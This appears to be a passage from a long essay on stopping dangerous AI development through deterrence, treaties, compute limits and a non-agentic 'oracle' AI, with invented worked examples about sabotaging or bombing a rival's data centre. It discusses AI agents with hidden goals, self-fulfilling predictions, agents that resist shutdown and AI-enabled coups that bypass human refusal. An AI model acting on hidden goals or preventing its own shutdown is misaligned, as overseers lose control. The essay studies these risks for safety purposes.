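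Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would rather lower the stakes of AI competition. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. If a country's AI industry can survive an attack, its rivals have less reason to attack, but they also lose their means of stopping its AI development.

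### Deterrence and weak pivotal acts

MAIM needs no superhuman adviser, because the United States and China already have spies, hackers and missiles. Strictly speaking, MAIM doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because that claim is only about acts that need an AI.

People haven't stopped their rivals from developing AI, but MAIM makes it harder to conclude from this that they can't do so without AI. States might be able to wreck each other's largest AI projects but be unwilling to. Abecassis asks why countries don't already threaten or sabotage each other's AI development, apart from export controls. According to Wildeford and Delaney, people see training an AI as a normal activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage, and governments aren't yet confident that superintelligence would be decisive. An oracle might change a government's mind about the danger,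 but the government would still have to accept the risk of war.

If states lack only the will, they need a superhuman plan less than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But even successful sabotage would not be a pivotal act, because it would affect only the projects that states noticed and dared to attack, and they would have to repeat it whenever a developer rebuilt. To stop rivals permanently, states would need either their rivals' consent or far better methods, which an oracle might provide.

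### The draft international agreement

Some people who once looked to pivotal acts now favour agreements between governments. Abecassis recalls that in 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, with member governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Another participant in the online debate used to imagine a safe AI that would help create digital copies of human minds, which could then finish solving alignment. That person now thinks alignment is too difficult for anyone to rely on such an AI, and wants governments to ban dangerous technology instead. These plans still involve force, but governments would use it openly to enforce an announced rule.

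*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a possible coalition led by the United States and China, who would be the first members of its executive council. With only two members, neither could outvote the other. This would address Stalin's objection to the Baruch Plan, which was that the Soviet Union could be outvoted. But either country might be able to block action against itself.

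The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller ones. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal, though people could keep using existing models.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would need about two years to reach the banned level. But according to the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to a third every year. After one year, the same chips could match the result of a banned run in about eight months, and after two years, in less than three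 months.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues call this unfortunate but necessary, and they worry about sudden advances as well as steady improvement. The transformer, for example, improved algorithms by about as much as two years of normal progress.

The coalition would check that members comply by tracing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and by giving inspectors physical access to the chips. Research is harder to monitor because it doesn't require a large facility. But Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview these researchers and encourage their coworkers to report violations.

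If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the country's AI development. That phrase presumably covers sabotage and bombing, so Yudkowsky's complaint about vague language applies to it too.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt might last a couple of years before somebody else did. They therefore want every country to take part, and they expect the restrictions to last until alignment research has a long record of success, which could take decades. They admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist, so they propose to build up to it in stages.

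### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, which would allow AI to keep improving, but more slowly. It describes, as a recommendation rather than a forecast, a world in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training and selling AI under a shared limit on its abilities, which both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts, keep the AIs at that level under guard and put them to work on alignment. Around 2040, when the governments are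 sure they can trust the AIs, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons.

The forecasters think the two countries could find at least 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China hid the rest and used them to build a military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to the AI Futures Project, a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, so it wouldn't be worth starting.

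One reader objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China might gain by signing the agreement and cheating even if its secret project never won. This is a fair criticism of an estimate that counts only outright victory. But China would also have to slow its open projects, and if inspectors found the secret one, the United States could resume the race while still ahead.

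The two plans differ on what makes hidden chips dangerous. In the scenario, a secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. That is a small share of the world's total, but more than 30,000 times what Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share. The forecasters think the share matters too, because a small secret project falls behind large open ones that keep advancing. A complete halt would leave no such open projects, so each hidden chip would matter more.

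Neither plan suits a short window. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, and Yudkowsky's window is at most two years. An oracle might shorten the design work, but people would still have to manufacture the equipment, install it and move the chips. Governments could start this work before they agree on anything else. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures.

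The agreement would then have to last. Alexander notes that US-Russian nuclear arms-control agreements held for decades before they broke down, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He sees this as a reason to finish the work within a decade or two, whereas Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue for as long as necessary.

### What the plans assume about leaders

Governments will agree to hold back only if they think they'll be better off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) contrasts two models of this choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both would prefer to hold back together, but each will race if it expects the other to.

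Suppose a country values a joint halt at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between the two at 3, and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it is more than 60% sure that the other country will too. Good verification could provide that confidence. But if the country values racing alone at 12, it should race no matter how sure it is that the other will hold back, and better verification won't help.

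Leaders will probably choose a joint halt over racing alone only if they fear losing control of their own AI. Scher and colleagues say neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. In Plan A, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave normally. China agrees partly because it shares the fear and partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States is ahead and so has more to lose from a tie, but Plan A largely avoids this problem by assuming that the American government decides well.

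Later in the scenario, trustworthy AI forecasters persuade voters and politicians to support sensible policies. An oracle that existed before the negotiations could do the same earlier, if leaders believed it. It could tell an American president how likely he was to lose control of his own country's AI, and which concessions China would probably accept. But a Chinese leader would have less reason to believe an American oracle, especially if it advised him to stop.

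### Trusting an oracle that one side owns

China would have two reasons to distrust an oracle owned by the United States. The oracle might be dishonest, or the Americans might hide answers they disliked and invent others. A design like Scientist AI is meant to prevent the first problem, but it can't prevent the second.

The oracle would therefore be most useful in negotiations when both sides could check its answers. For example, it might design a tamper-resistant device for monitoring chips, and engineers from both countries could take the device apart and try to defeat it. They couldn't be sure of finding a weakness that a superhuman designer had hidden, so they might prefer a simpler design that they fully understood, even if it monitored less.

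Predictions of cheating would be harder to share. China would hardly accept an American oracle's prediction that China probably had a secret data centre. But inspectors could use the prediction to decide where to look, since the draft agreement allows for challenge inspections. If they found chips there, nobody would have to trust the oracle. If they found nothing, the United States would have wasted an inspection and lost some goodwill. Under MAIM, the same false alarm could lead to an attack. An oracle that is often right but sometimes wrong is therefore much safer to use under an agreement that allows inspections than under MAIM.

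The two countries could also build an oracle together, or build one each and compare the answers. A joint oracle would reveal each side's questions to the other, and both sides would have to verify how it was trained. Separate oracles would avoid these problems, but if they disagreed about whether China was cheating, the governments would still have no agreed answer.

Other states might not tolerate an oracle powerful enough to help. Foreign spies would see a huge data centre training a very capable model, and would have only the owners' word that the model did nothing but answer questions. Under MAIM, the project could become a target. The draft agreement would ban training the oracle if that took more than 10²⁴ operations, as training a leading model almost certainly would. Plan A would permit the oracle up to the shared limit, but would also make such systems available to everyone, including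 people who wanted advice on how to cheat.

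## Whether people and an oracle together form an agent

Other governments might fear an oracle even if they believed its owners' description of it. LawZero designed Scientist AI to have no goals and few means of acting, but the people who act on its answers have goals and many ways to pursue them. If those people and the oracle together behave like an agent, the design may only have moved the danger from the oracle to the institution that uses it.

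### Acting on advice

Readers raised this problem on LessWrong when Bengio and colleagues announced their 2025 paper there. One wrote that if people run the experiments the system suggests, or act on its advice in any way, the system is an agent. Another replied that an AI is an agent because of how it was made, regardless of what people do with its answers. A third compared the case to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Some philosophers say that the man and his rules together understand Chinese, and a model and its users might likewise together be an agent even if the model alone is not.

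Matt MacDermott (mattmacdermott), one of the paper's authors, gave the fullest answer. He accepts that people can turn an oracle into an agent, but rejects the stronger claim that an oracle is either useless or just as much an agent as any other system. He argues that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to cause certain outcomes, so they will change those outputs if they expect people to respond differently. An oracle's answers depend on a standard such as truth, and stay the same whatever people do with them.

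Suppose a government plans to do the opposite of any advice it gets about a chip factory. An agent that wanted the factory destroyed would advise protecting it. An oracle asked how many chips the factory makes would give the same number whether the people asking meant to bomb the factory or defend it.

MacDermott seems to be right about the oracle, but his test gives a different result for the oracle and the government together. If the rival moves its chips, the government asks a new question, gets a new answer and goes after the new site. Together, they change their behaviour to reach the same outcome, as an agent does. The reader's original claim is therefore true only of the combination.

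*Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* describes a common philosophical model in which an agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, and also considers whether groups can be agents. The model fits the combination of people and an oracle quite well. In a government with an oracle, the machine supplies many of the beliefs, while officials supply the desires and intentions. But the government was already an agent before it had an oracle, with goals, courts and an army, and the oracle mainly makes it more intelligent. The danger depends on whose goals the combination pursues and whether anyone can still stop it.

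Another reader thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. This reader's example was an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality. Anyone who plays its top-rated move every turn has a chess engine, which differs from the classifier only in that its outputs are labelled "moves".

MacDermott answered that training methods lie on a spectrum. At one end, developers might reward a system for a company's share price over several years while it took many actions every second. Current language models are some distance from that end, because developers reward them for the results of much shorter tasks. At the other end, developers score each answer by itself, never by its consequences. He thinks a competent system trained at the first end would almost certainly be a powerful agent, and that one trained at the other end is much less likely to be an agent. This is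 a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals in an oracle, but people could still use the chess classifier to win games just as easily.

Safer training may also require more computing power. A commenter pointed out that if agency helps a system solve problems, developers would need more computing power to get the same ability from an oracle, and the extra computing power might itself make agency more likely. Nobody in the discussion knew how large the net effect would be. Operators couldn't save computing power by settling for a weaker oracle, because they would need one capable enough to help them stop a rival.

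### Predictions that make themselves true

In a footnote, MacDermott set aside predictions that affect whether they come true. Such predictions matter a good deal to people who ask an oracle about their own plans.

Suppose a government will send its best people on an operation if the oracle gives it a 90% chance of success, but will make only a token effort if the oracle gives it 20%. If the best people would have a 90% chance and a token effort a 20% chance, either forecast would be accurate. Even a slight preference for success or failure could then determine which forecast the oracle gives, and so greatly change the operation's chance of success.

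Fornasiere and colleagues would deal with this problem during training. They would ask how likely an event would be if the oracle gave a certain answer, which might not be its real one, and repeat this for several answers. The training would then not reward the oracle for making its own predictions come true. They say getting accurate replies to such questions is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about an imagined world in which the oracle doesn't exist or has no influence.

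*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives less reason for hope. It concludes that an oracle that doesn't consider the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make one more likely through training. Imagined worlds help, but the ones people know how to set up are less safe than some they don't know how to set up.

Predictions about an imagined world without the oracle would also be of limited use to the operators, who want to know what will happen after they read the answer. They can partly avoid this problem by describing the action fully in the question, so that each question has one true answer. For example, they could ask how likely the operation is to succeed with 200 experts and how likely with 20, rather than whether it will succeed. This works less well for predicting the rival's behaviour, because a rival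 that knows its opponents have an oracle may act differently for that reason alone.

### A planner that only describes plans

Ngo thought that the planner he described to Yudkowsky in 2021 might be much safer than a system that itself wanted to reach the goal. Yudkowsky answered that such a planner was "one line of outer shell command away" from acting. A shell command tells a computer to run a program, and this one would pass each step of the plan to an email account, a robot or another program that could carry it out.

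Ediz Ucar made the same point on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and added that somebody would soon build agents even if careful developers built only oracles. The AI researcher David Krueger did not disagree, but replied that the careful developers themselves might go a long time without agents.

Yudkowsky is probably right that the extra line would be easy to write, but it could still make a large difference to an institution, because without it somebody has to read each step before anything happens. MacDermott similarly worries much more about an oracle that software connects to the world in a continuous loop than about one that writes a plan for people to follow. He thinks the loop could produce a dangerous agent in the same way as long training with rewards. One of the people he was arguing with was not so sure about the plan.

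People can also give up the benefit of reading the steps even if they add no software. Another commenter gave the example of asking an oracle what code to put in a robot and then putting it in, where the person only copies the code and makes no decision.

### How to make an agent out of predictions

In 2025, Bengio presented Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. By April 2026, he was also planning to build an agent from it, as he explained in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that the world is demanding agents, and that an honest predictor can answer questions about actions as well as facts. People can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to decide what to do. He believed that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety also applies to the agent if developers train the predictor in a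 modified way. He had not yet published the proofs.

The simplest version takes the action with the highest probability:

*a*\* = the action *a* for which *P*(*G* and *S* | *a*, *c*) is greatest

*G* means that the action achieves the goal, *S* that it meets the safety condition, and *c* is the situation. The predictor supplies *P* but has no goal of its own. The goal enters only through the question and the decision to take the best-scoring action.

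As an example with invented numbers, suppose the operators want to close a rival's data centre in another country and are considering three actions. The last column is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of avoiding harm, assuming success and harm are independent.

| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm | Chance of success without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade the host country to close it | 40% | 1% | 39.6% |
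| Sabotage its power supply | 70% | 10% | 63% |
| Bomb it | 95% | 40% | 57% |

Operators who used this simple form of Bengio's question would choose sabotage. If they looked only at the chance of success, they would choose bombing. If they refused any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, they would have to choose persuasion. The oracle's predictions are the same in all three cases, so the action depends on which rule people choose.

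The simple form also has a serious flaw, because it treats an action that fails harmlessly as no better than one that causes a disaster. Doing nothing scores zero, since it never achieves the goal. An action with a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of disaster scores slightly more than zero, so the rule would prefer it to doing nothing. Operators could fix this by setting a limit on harm, or by weighing the harm against the benefit. If success is worth 1 and harm costs *k*, an action is worth

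*chance of success* − *k* × *chance of harm*

Bombing is then best if *k* is below about 0.8, sabotage if it is between 0.8 and 3.3, persuasion if it is between 3.3 and 40, and doing nothing if it is above 40. A war between nuclear powers would probably be far more than 40 times as bad as closing one data centre would be good.

### What the question leaves out

In the example, most of the 40% chance of harm from bombing comes from retaliation. Suppose the operators forget to mention retaliation and ask only about deaths at the site. They plan to attack at night, when the building is nearly empty, so the chance of harm, counted this way, falls to 5% for bombing, 4% for sabotage and zero for persuasion.

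| Rule | Choice if the question covers every harm | Choice if it covers only deaths at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of success | Bombing | Bombing |
| Highest chance of success without harm | Sabotage | Bombing |
| Highest chance of success with at most a 5% chance of harm | Persuasion | Bombing |

All three rules now select bombing. If the operators weigh harm against benefit, bombing remains the best choice as long as they consider harm less than 11 times as bad as success is good. The oracle has answered every question truthfully, and training it to be more honest would not have helped.

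A real system would also compare far more than three actions. Like Yudkowsky, a researcher in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* says the search itself is dangerous, because it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that don't kill everyone.

A wider search finds better plans, but it also finds more disastrous plans that Scientist AI's estimator wrongly passes as safe, and it tends to select them. Suppose the generator proposes 10,000 plans, 1,000 of them disastrous, and the estimator wrongly passes 1% of the disastrous ones. Ten disastrous plans then get through, and if plans that ignore the damage they cause tend to work better, those ten are probably near the top of the list. Operators who looked at only ten plans would expect one to be disastrous, and the estimator would nearly always catch it.

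### From one question to constant advice

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper that people can turn their system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and then repeatedly giving it observations of what each action led to. Operators trying to stop a rival would have good reason to do this, because the rival's responses would soon make any fixed plan out of date.

The more often people consult the oracle, the more the whole arrangement has of the three components of agency.

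| How people use the oracle | Intelligence behind the decisions | Source of the goal | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for a written plan | The oracle's in the plan, people's when something unexpected happens | People, who can change their minds | The institution's staff and equipment, at human speed |
| Every day | Mostly the oracle's, with people reviewing the main choices | People, though each question builds on earlier answers | The same, with much faster changes of direction |
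| Constantly, with automatic approval | The oracle's | The wording of a standing question | Everything connected to the system, at machine speed |

Goals change the most from the first row to the last. People who use a written plan still know why they wanted it, and can drop it if it does more harm than good. With automatic approval, the system pursues whatever the standing question describes. If the question asks how to minimise a rival's computing power, the oracle will keep recommending attacks even after the rival has agreed to stop training dangerous systems, because the rival will still have computers. People could rewrite the question, but somebody would first have to notice that it was wrong.

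It's hard to say exactly when people and an oracle become the kind of agent that Bengio wanted to avoid. A reasonable place to draw the line is where a person who wanted to stop the next action would no longer have the time or knowledge to do so. By that standard, how often people consult the oracle is only a rough guide. Officials might consult one ten times a day about the wording of a treaty and keep full control of the treaty. But an army and its oracle could already form such an agent, even with officers approving each strike by hand, if those officers trusted the recommendations as much as some reportedly trusted Maven's.

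Competition pushes institutions towards automatic approval. A commenter on an older defence of oracles pointed out that removing people can be an advantage in itself, as it is for firms that trade shares in fractions of a second. An organisation that has gained from every earlier step of automation will probably argue that the next step is harmless.

### Which dangers the design removes

People could suffer three quite different kinds of harm from an oracle.

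The oracle might have its own goals and choose answers that advance them. Scientist AI should prevent this if the training works as its designers hope. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio said he expects a mathematical guarantee that the chance of the AI doing something bad of its own accord is vanishingly small. Critics doubt that the training will work, partly because of the self-fulfilling predictions. If it does work, it removes an important danger, and operators could believe the oracle's answers.

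Operators could also follow an honest plan that turns out to be harmful. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer, where the truthful answer might be a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. Similarly, an engineer might ask for the design of a cheap fusion power station and get one that works but also makes it easy for anyone to build a bomb.

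The non-agentic design reduces the danger of harmful plans but doesn't remove it. Operators can ask what else a plan would lead to, and an honest oracle will tell them, whereas a deceptive one would hide the problem. They can also have a second copy check every plan for harm, as the guardrail that Bengio proposes would do. But both methods depend on somebody describing the relevant harms. A broad question, such as whether people would regret the plan if they understood all of its effects, would catch more harms than a list, but the oracle would have to predict people's values as well as events, and people disagree about values.

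The operators might also have bad aims. Bengio told Wiblin that his guarantee doesn't cover this. A filter that blocks dangerous questions can stop customers from misusing an oracle, but its owners can switch the filter off. An honest oracle may even make bad owners more dangerous, because they can rely on its advice.

### Concentrated power

Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably a more likely catastrophe than people losing control of AI. He changed his mind partly because he sees a technical way to prevent accidental loss of control but no comparable way to stop people from abusing the technology. He argues that such a regime would be harder to remove than twentieth-century dictatorships because it could use AI to watch everyone, shape public opinion and help develop weapons that could destroy countries that disagreed.

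His remedy is for a group of countries to agree to develop AI safely, to share its benefits and never to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. Several countries would then jointly control the most powerful systems. A secret operation to stop every other developer would come close to breaking the promise not to dominate others, even if the people behind it only wanted to prevent a disaster.

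*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that anyone who seizes a state has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running. Some of those people can refuse, warn others or work badly, and leaders who expect this are less likely to try. Advanced AI could do these people's work instead. The paper describes three main risks: AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties built into a system, and a few people having sole access to the most useful AI abilities.

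Only an oracle's owners would have access to it. But an oracle can't patrol a street or run a ministry, so its owners would still need many people to cooperate. Discussions of oracles often overlook this advantage over agents. The protection is only partial, because an oracle could tell its owners which officers would obey, whom to keep uninformed, and how to divide the work so that nobody saw its purpose.

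### Slowness and refusal as safeguards

Slow officials, leaks and refusals make any plan hard to carry out, whether it is good or bad. If operators find a way around these obstacles, they also remove them for everyone who later controls the oracle.

A simple calculation shows when this is a serious problem. Suppose each person who has to cooperate in a plan could stop it, by refusing or by telling someone, and that the chance of this is 5% for an attempt to seize power, 0.1% for an ordinary lawful plan, such as inspecting data centres, and 2% for a plan to destroy other countries' data centres. These numbers are invented. The table gives the chance that nobody stops each plan if people decide independently.

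| People who must cooperate | Seizure of power | Lawful inspections | Attack on foreign data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% | 13% |
| 5 | 77% | 99.5% | 90% |

Inspections create hardly any conflict between succeeding at the task and preventing a seizure of power. The government can involve 100 people, accept a 10% chance of failure and keep nearly complete protection against a seizure of power. The attack on data centres is much harder because it will probably fail if it needs 100 people, and an arrangement that needs only five would also let most attempts to seize power succeed.

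The conflict is severe because a pivotal act looks much like an abuse of power to the people who have to help. In both cases a few leaders ask for secrecy, say the danger is extreme and want to use force that no court has approved. A plan's supporters therefore need to weaken the protections against coups to the extent that the plan resembles one.

But many limits on execution don't protect anyone from abuse, such as engineers' inability to design a reliable monitoring device for chips, or the six months lawyers take to find a loophole. An oracle could help with these tasks without changing how many people have to agree. This would suit public methods such as laws and treaties, where most of the necessary cooperation is open. It would help much less if the operators had only three months, since they would also have to hurry the legislature.

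Refusal is a safeguard only when people know what they are taking part in. Most workers on the Manhattan Project could not have objected to building an atomic bomb, because they didn't know they were building one. Involving 100 people also doesn't help much if they all owe their jobs to the same leader. In the calculation above, they count as 100 independent chances to stop a plan, but they might behave more like one person.

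A few people with opposed interests might therefore restrain the operators better than a large loyal staff. For example, each question could require approval from both the government and the opposition, and a judge could read every answer. Five people could do this quickly enough even if there were little time to act. But the opposition might refuse to help with a plan that would make the government more popular, and each additional institution is another place where a foreign spy could discover the plan.

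### Asking for a safe agent

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, responds to the argument that oracles are pointless because agents will always be more useful. Byrnes suggested that if an oracle isn't powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a better one, and also how to design a safe agent. He had low confidence in these ideas, and in 2022 he added a note saying that the essay had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

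The idea that people and an oracle together form an agent is still worth taking seriously. LawZero also wants its system to help build more intelligent AI, and Bengio's predictor-based agent would turn an oracle into an agent more directly. Bengio urges companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation. A truly honest oracle would be a much better designer than those systems.

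Byrnes's proposal would remove most of the limits on execution. A safe agent could watch a rival continuously and respond to each move. It would also avoid the problems Soares raised about plans written in advance, because it could decide what to do as events unfolded.

But operators would first have to build the agent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they spent two weeks asking for the design, six checking it, four getting approval, 13 training the agent and eight testing it. The agent would be ready after 33 weeks. That fits within a two-year window, but a three-month window would close before training finished.

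The operators would also have to know that the design was safe. They could test parts of it, as with any plan, but a mistake would be much more serious than a flaw in a treaty, which people can abandon halfway through, because a powerful agent with the wrong goals might prevent them from switching it off. They would therefore need to be more confident in the design than in almost any other answer the oracle gave them.

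Another part of Byrnes's essay counts against the idea. He argues that a world with only oracles would be easier to keep safe, because outside auditors might be able to check a simple rule that AIs may only put "pixels onto a screen", and because turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would take some technical work. A rogue employee could fairly easily remove a safe agent's restraints, he says. Operators who asked for a safe agent would lose both advantages.

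Commenters doubted that the advantages would last. One thought an unrestricted agent would always be more capable than a person with an oracle, so a world of oracles could only be temporary. Elsewhere, mattmacdermott treats a temporary arrangement as acceptable. He argues that if developers use oracles only until they have solved the safety problems of agents, a fairly small group of leading developers would have to cooperate for a while, rather than everyone forever. That is easier, but it assumes that the leaders would hold back for long enough and that nobody outside the group would catch up.

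A safe agent would also bring back the problem of power. If "safe" means it does what its owners want, it could replace soldiers and officials who might have refused orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build AI systems to refuse to help with coups. An agent that refused illegal orders could restore some of the lost human restraint. But it might also refuse to attack a foreign developer without lawful authority, and the operators would then need the approval they had hoped to avoid.

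The more promising use of the oracle's design may be to give it away. Many developers building risky agents would presumably prefer safe ones if they cost no more and worked as well, and Bengio believes his method could meet both conditions. In the earlier example, operators with a 90% chance of stopping each of five rivals had only a 59% chance of stopping all five. If four of the rivals adopted a safe design, the operators would have only one left to stop, and their chance of success would rise to 90%.

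To be persuaded, the four developers would have to believe that the design was safe, so the operators would have to publish enough for outsiders to check it. Persuading them wouldn't require secrecy, force or a superhuman agent. The fifth developer might be a state that wanted an agent for conquest, or a group that wanted AI to replace humanity. It could also read the published design and use whatever made its own agent more capable.
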